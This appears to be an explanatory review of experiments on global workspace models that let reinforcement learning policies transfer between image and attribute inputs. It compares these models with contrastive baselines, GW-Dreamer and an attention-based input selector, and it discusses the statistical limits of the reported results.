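Success in Factory is surprising because a policy trained on attribute vectors has always had the table's position as input, but when it runs on images, the robot may start with its back to the table. The encoder's training images don't include that view.

This may not matter much in this task. The policy will treat whatever the encoder outputs for an empty view as a table at some position. If that position stays on one side, the robot keeps turning that way until the real table appears. A full circle takes 32 steps at top turning speed, so even turning the wrong way adds only some extra turning. If the position flipped between left and right, the robot could swing back and forth, and if it were straight ahead, the robot could drive into a wall. The high average returns suggest that neither happened often.

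This explanation is a conjecture, since the team reports only one average over all starting directions. Separate results for episodes that begin with the table in view and out of view would test it. They would also show whether the workspace encoder handles unfamiliar views well in general or whether its errors just have little effect on this task. Those errors would matter much more if the robot had to remember a table it had seen earlier, because the encoders have no memory.

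### How repeatable the results are

The team repeated the Simple Shapes experiments with a second reinforcement learning algorithm, advantage actor-critic (A2C). With the workspace model, A2C policies again did as well as unimodal ones, both on the modality they were trained on and after the switch to the other. AVAE did about as well with full data but poorly with low data. The workspace without cycles and the CLIP-like baseline did worse with either amount of data. The main finding therefore doesn't depend on proximal policy optimisation, at least in the easier environment. The team did not report an A2C run in Factory.

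Each bar in the charts averages five runs that differ in the random seed for policy training. The 95% confidence intervals come from bootstrapping, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the observed results. With so few runs, two algorithms with the same true performance can look different. In an example from *How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018), a standard test comparing two such algorithms after five runs each gave *p* = 0.031, and the bootstrap interval for the difference excluded zero. *Position* (Jordan, White and colleagues, 2024) simulated benchmarks of eight algorithms on fourteen tasks and found that bootstrap intervals needed between 10 and 100 seeds to reach their stated confidence level, depending on how the benchmark weighted the tasks.

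The contrast between near-optimal transfer and failed transfer is large enough that it would probably hold with more seeds. Finer comparisons are less certain, such as whether the workspace model loses no performance when it switches modalities, or how far the workspace without cycles closes the gap between images and attributes in Factory.

A bigger gap in the evidence is that the seeds vary only the policy, and the team reports no variation across separately trained workspaces. If one training run happened to produce two encoders that matched badly, or unusually well, all five policies built on them would be affected together, and the error bars would still be narrow. Luck is unlikely to explain the workspace model's success in four settings, since each setting needed a new workspace. But a few more training runs could change the results for AVAE, which succeeded only once, or for the workspace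 without cycles, which failed with full data.

### A comparison that is missing

Unlike most sensor readings, an attribute vector lists the quantities from which the environment computes the reward, so translating an image into attributes amounts to estimating the state of the simulator. A simple alternative to the shared space would be to train a network to predict the attribute vector from the image, then feed its predictions to an ordinary policy trained on attribute vectors. With 500,000 pairs in Simple Shapes, this would probably work well. For the other direction, a second network could predict the image code from the attributes.

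The workspace model can already translate between the two modalities in both directions. For example, *d*<sub>attr</sub>(*e*<sub>v</sub>(*o*<sub>v</sub>)) is an attribute vector predicted from a visual observation. The team could have run the unimodal policies on these translated inputs with no new training. If those policies had done equally well, the benefit would have come from good translation, and the shared space would only have been a convenient way to let one policy accept both inputs. The published comparisons do not show whether this is the case. The team names text and the robot's joint positions as modalities to test next. This shortcut would be much less available with joint positions, because they do not contain the location of a table.

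## What related experiments say about why it works

In *Zero-shot cross-modal transfer of Reinforcement Learning policies through a Global Workspace*, policies built on the CLIP-like baseline did poorly both before and after the switch of modality. Contrastive training may have dropped details the agent needs, and the two encoders may also have mapped the same scene to vectors with the same direction but different lengths. This mismatch can't explain the poor results before the switch, when the policy uses only one encoder, but both problems could have contributed afterward.

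### What contrastive training leaves out

Devillers and colleagues had compared the same kinds of training on simpler tasks. They trained each model on 500,000 pairs of Simple Shapes images and English descriptions, froze the encoders, and tested how well they could identify the type of shape from the encodings. In one test, they trained a linear classifier on the image encodings. In another, they encoded 100 sentences about each type, averaged the results to make a prototype, and assigned each image to the most similar prototype. They also tried averaging the language network's outputs first and encoding the average.

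| Training | Linear classifier on images | Prototypes, encoded then averaged | Prototypes, averaged then encoded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace model | 99.9% | 98.6% | 84.8% |
| Workspace without cycles | 99.0% | 97.5% | 74.0% |
| Contrastive only | 89.6% | 87.2% | 59.5% |

Guessing would give 33%. The linear classifier is trained and tested only on images, so a mismatch between modalities can't affect its score. With 1,000 test images, sampling error is about one percentage point, much less than the nine-point gap between contrastive training and the workspace trained without cycle losses. The translation loss therefore accounts for most of the difference, and the cycle losses added less than a point.

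The result is consistent with the shortcut problem, since colour, size, position and direction together identify almost any pair in a batch without the type of shape. But a linear classifier can miss information that is encoded nonlinearly, and a policy network might recover some of it.

A bigger limitation is that this test didn't measure position or orientation, which the agent in Simple Shapes needs. The agent doesn't need to know the type of shape. The English descriptions also give position only in rough terms such as "top right", whereas the attribute vectors in the policy experiments give exact numbers. The test shows that contrastive training can lose information about a scene, but it's only a reasonable guess that the training lost the information the agent needed.

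Devillers and colleagues found the same ranking on real photographs. They used COCO Captions, in which each photograph has five captions written by people, and tested how well the models could find the right caption for a photograph, or the right photograph for a caption, among 1,000 candidates. The workspace model did better than a model with contrastive training alone. The comparison is not quite fair, because the contrastive model learned only from the fifth of the training data that was paired, while the cycle losses let the workspace model use all the photographs and captions.

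Their next test removed this advantage by giving both models every pair. They then trained linear classifiers to sort images from ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 categories, using the encodings learned on COCO. Accuracy was 55.7% with the workspace model's encodings and 50.3% with the contrastive ones. Since this test also used only images, the gap suggests that the contrastive encodings lost more information or made it less accessible. The workspace model lost some too, because the image network that fed both models had been trained on ImageNet, and networks of its type usually classify about 76% of the images correctly.

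Devillers and colleagues ran each synthetic experiment with only one random seed. The margin of error they give for ImageNet (0.2 points) reflects variation across categories, not across training runs. Contrastive training came last in all these tests, which makes a fluke unlikely, but the exact size of the gaps is uncertain.

### Rules that survive a mismatch

The prototype test is a transfer between modalities, because it sorts images using a rule made from sentences. The contrastive-only model scored 87.2%, 2.4 points below the linear classifier trained on its image encodings. The two methods differ, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but most of this model's errors probably came from information missing from the encodings rather than from the change of modality.

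OpenAI's CLIP classifies images in the same way. It encodes the category names as text and uses the results as the weights of a linear classifier for images. Radford and colleagues reported 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet without training on its labelled examples. This is strong evidence that contrastive training can support transfer in at least some cases, especially given CLIP's modality gap.

Classification can tolerate such a gap because, like retrieval, it only ranks candidates. Suppose every text encoding equals the matching image encoding plus a fixed vector *g*. If *x* is the encoding of an image and *p*<sub>k</sub> is where the prototype of class *k* would lie among the images, the text prototype lies at *p*<sub>k</sub> + *g*. Its dot product with the image is

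*x* · (*p*<sub>k</sub> + *g*) = *x* · *p*<sub>k</sub> + *x* · *g*

The last term is the same for every class. As long as the prototypes have equal lengths, the gap leaves their ranking unchanged.

A policy has no such protection. Take a simple one that gives each action *a* a score *w*<sub>a</sub> · *z* and picks the highest. If the new modality shifts *z* by *g*, the score becomes

*w*<sub>a</sub> · (*z* + *g*) = *w*<sub>a</sub> · *z* + *w*<sub>a</sub> · *g*

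The extra term now depends on the action. If "left" scores 1.0 and "right" 0.8, and the shift adds −0.1 to "left" and 0.3 to "right", the agent wrongly goes right. Classifiers trained on one modality's encodings can make the same kind of error, but their errors don't build up from one image to the next.

A simple way to test how much a fixed gap matters is to remove it by subtracting each modality's average encoding. This requires no pairs, only similar collections of scenes. If policies trained on centred contrastive encodings transferred without a further drop in performance but still did poorly on both modalities, lost information would be the main problem. If they transferred no better than before, the mismatch would have to be more complicated than a shift, such as a difference in length that varies from scene to scene.

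### The odd-one-out task

Devillers and colleagues also tested a transfer more like that of the policies. In each trial, a small network received the encodings of three scenes. Two scenes shared at least one attribute, such as colour or orientation, and the network had to pick the third, which differed from both in every attribute. The team trained the network only on images, with the encoders frozen, and then tested it on three descriptions, or on two descriptions and one image.

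The workspace model and the workspace without cycles transferred well. Models trained on translation alone, or on translation and full cycles, did much worse when the modality changed but stayed above chance. Devillers and colleagues suggest that the networks had learned to pick the encoding farthest from the other two. That strategy would partly work with any encoder that keeps similar scenes close together.

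The mixed trials are the most informative. If descriptions and images had occupied separate regions of the shared space, the single image would often have looked like the odd one out just because it was an image. Good results on these trials suggest that the gap between descriptions and images was small in both workspaces.

The contrastive loss made the difference between success and failure here. This suggests that the CLIP-like baseline failed because it used that loss alone, not because of the loss itself. However, Devillers and colleagues did not run a contrastive-only model on this task, so these results don't establish whether the transfer required decoders.

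It is harder to explain why the workspace without cycles transferred here but failed with policies. The weight on the contrastive loss may be part of the reason. Devillers and colleagues chose the best of three values (0.1, 1 and 10) for each model, while the policy experiments used 0.1 throughout. The tasks also differ in the precision they require. Picking one of three scenes takes only a rough comparison, whereas an agent that misjudges its position by a pixel may never stop exactly at the centre.

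The cycle losses reduce the amount of paired data needed. A model trained with them on 5,000 pairs of images and attribute vectors translated about as well as a model trained without them on 30,000. In Factory, the reduction was about sevenfold at 200 pairs. Adding unpaired data beyond roughly 50,000 scenes in Simple Shapes and 10,000 in Factory helped little.

But saving data can't be the whole explanation for the policy results, because the workspace without cycles failed even when every scene was paired. There, the cycle losses added constraints but no new scenes. To test whether adding the demi-cycle loss would be enough to fix this, one could train a workspace with demi-cycles but no full cycles and run the policies on it.

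### An agent that learns from imagined episodes

In 2025, the Toulouse group combined the workspace with Dreamer, a reinforcement learning method that learns to predict how the environment responds to actions and trains its policy on imagined episodes. Their agent, GW-Dreamer, takes in the image and the attributes together and makes these predictions in the workspace, using vectors of only ten numbers.

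The team compared it with five other agents in Simple Shapes by counting the environment steps each agent took to reach 75% of the best return that any of the six achieved.

| Agent | Steps to the criterion |
|---|---|
| Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) | just under 1,000,000 |
| PPO on autoencoder codes | 400,000 |
| PPO on workspace encodings | 200,000 |
| Dreamer | about 200,000 |
| Dreamer on autoencoder codes | about 200,000 |
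| GW-Dreamer | 20,000 |

The agents that used autoencoder codes are the best comparison, because they also had compact inputs from networks trained in advance. Replacing those codes with workspace encodings cut the number of steps by half for PPO and by about 90% for Dreamer. These counts leave out the scenes used to train the workspace, which matters most in the comparison with standard Dreamer. The 90% figure is rough, because the error bands on the learning curves show variation within a moving window rather than between training runs.

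In the first version of the team's paper, GW-Dreamer learned faster than standard Dreamer but ended with a slightly lower return. In the project's report to the European Union, published on the research portal CORDIS, the team writes that its agents outperform DreamerV3, the third version of Dreamer. The first version of the paper supports that claim for learning speed but not for final return. In the CORDIS report, the team also gives the saving in labelled data as 5 to 10 times, compared with 4 to 7 times in the paper by Devillers and colleagues.

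The team then removed either the images or the attributes from the trained agents. The two agents that used the workspace stayed above the criterion, but performance collapsed in all the agents tested without it, including Dreamer.

Like policy transfer, this test depends on how closely a scene's image encoding, *z*<sub>v</sub>, matches its attribute encoding, *z*<sub>attr</sub>. With both inputs present, the agent receives the average of the encodings, ½*z*<sub>v</sub> + ½*z*<sub>attr</sub>. When the attributes disappear, the team gives the image full weight, and the agent receives *z*<sub>v</sub>. If the encodings differ by a vector δ, the agent's input moves by δ/2. It would move by δ if a policy trained only on attributes switched to images, so losing an input is an easier test than changing modality.

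The baselines were also at a disadvantage because the team had not trained them to handle missing inputs. The workspace agents' policies were not trained for this either, but their encoders had learned to represent a scene from one modality alone, and the team adjusted the weights by hand when an input was missing. A fairer baseline would be an agent trained with inputs sometimes removed.

*Targeted Modality Dropout for Real-Robot Manipulation Robust to Intermittent Vision Loss* (2026) describes such training on a real robot, using targeted dropout to hide some inputs during training. A standard policy succeeded in 14 of 30 trials with all its inputs but only 2 of 30 when it lost vision. A policy trained with targeted dropout succeeded in 15 of 30 with all its inputs, and its success rate fell less without vision. Another variant often failed even with every input available, so this kind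 of training can also hurt performance. The experiment tests missing inputs rather than transfer to a new modality, but it suggests that part of GW-Dreamer's advantage could disappear against baselines trained to handle missing inputs.

GW-Dreamer adds evidence that workspace encodings are useful for control and that the two modalities match closely. But none of its baselines used contrastive encodings, so it can't show why the CLIP-like baseline failed.

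### Letting the system choose its inputs

GW-Dreamer's fixed weights work only if someone knows which input has failed. Bertin-Johannet, Scipio and colleagues (2026), in *An Attention Mechanism for Robust Multimodal Integration in a Global Workspace Architecture*, trained a small selector to set the weights itself. It works on top of a frozen workspace in four steps:

1. Average the encodings *g*<sub>i</sub> of all the inputs and pass the result through a squashing function (tanh) to get a provisional state *z*<sub>0</sub>.
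2. Compute a query *q* = *Q*(*z*<sub>0</sub>) and, for each input, a key *k*<sub>i</sub> = *K*(*g*<sub>i</sub>), where *Q* and *K* are learned linear maps.
3. Turn the dot products into weights that add up to 1: α<sub>i</sub> = exp(*k*<sub>i</sub> · *q*) / Σ<sub>j</sub> exp(*k*<sub>j</sub> · *q*).
4. Combine the encodings with these weights: *z* = tanh(Σ<sub>i</sub> α<sub>i</sub>*g*<sub>i</sub>).

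For example, if two inputs have dot products of 2 and 0, their weights are about 0.88 and 0.12. This weighting method follows the query-and-key design that VanRullen and Kanai proposed, except that it runs only once per scene and has no memory of earlier scenes.

The team used Simple Shapes with three modalities: images, attribute vectors and text. They trained the workspace and a set of classifiers on clean data, froze both, and then trained only the selector while adding noise to two of the three inputs. The selector has 4,544 parameters, compared with 92,578 and 113,340 for two established fusion methods that the team trained end to end on the noisy data. The selector still did better than either method at most of the noise levels it was not trained on.

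The selector also carried over to a modality it had never encountered. Bertin-Johannet and colleagues trained it on two modalities, one clean and one noisy, and then added a third, clean one. Accuracy rose because two of the three inputs were now clean and the selector weighted the new modality much like the familiar ones. With random weights, accuracy improved only slightly. In a related test, one modality was always noisy during training but could be the only clean input afterwards, and accuracy fell by less than five points.

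The third modality was new only to the selector, since the workspace had already learned to encode it. In the 2024 experiments, the modality to which a policy was transferred was likewise new only to the policy. In both cases, a rule learned on some encodings works on encodings from another source. The selector applies a single key map *K* to every modality, so it could hardly recognise a clean input from a new modality unless clean encodings were similar across modalities.

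In this workspace, the contrastive loss had a weight of 0.01, compared with 1 for translation and for both kinds of cycle. This is also consistent with the idea that decoding does much to bring the encodings together. But a weight doesn't measure a loss's real influence, and there is no contrastive-only workspace for comparison, so the weights can't establish that idea.

On real data, the benefit of attention was smaller but still clear. The team predicted film genres from posters and plot summaries in the MM-IMDb dataset, this time training the selector together with the workspace and adding no noise. The workspace scored 65.3 with attention and 60.4 with random weights on macro-F1, which gives every genre equal weight. The best competing system they listed scored 63.3, but the team's workspace had also learned from the genre labels as a third modality, so they caution against reading the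 scores as a strict ranking. All these tests involve classifying still scenes, so they don't show whether the selector would help an agent whose camera fails mid-episode.

### Evidence from other groups

All the workspace experiments above come from VanRullen's group in Toulouse, and several use the same simple environment. Work from other groups is mostly relevant to the broader question of what kind of training makes encodings interchangeable.

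The most relevant case is the contrastive method of Poklukar and colleagues, which coped with a missing modality in reinforcement learning. It compares the encoding of each modality with an encoding of all the modalities together, rather than only comparing the modalities with one another, so each encoder learns to match a fuller description of the scene. Its success suggests that decoders are not always necessary for control across modalities. The failure in the 2024 experiments may be specific to one contrastive loss, used in a very small shared space on tasks that need exact positions.

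In *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control*, Zhou, Hou and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra, a large multimodal model, could control robots directly with no task-specific training. It succeeded in 76% of trials on the simulated benchmark RoboTwin 2.0 and 40% on real robots. However, they did not train a policy on one modality and run it on another, so their results don't test cross-modal transfer.
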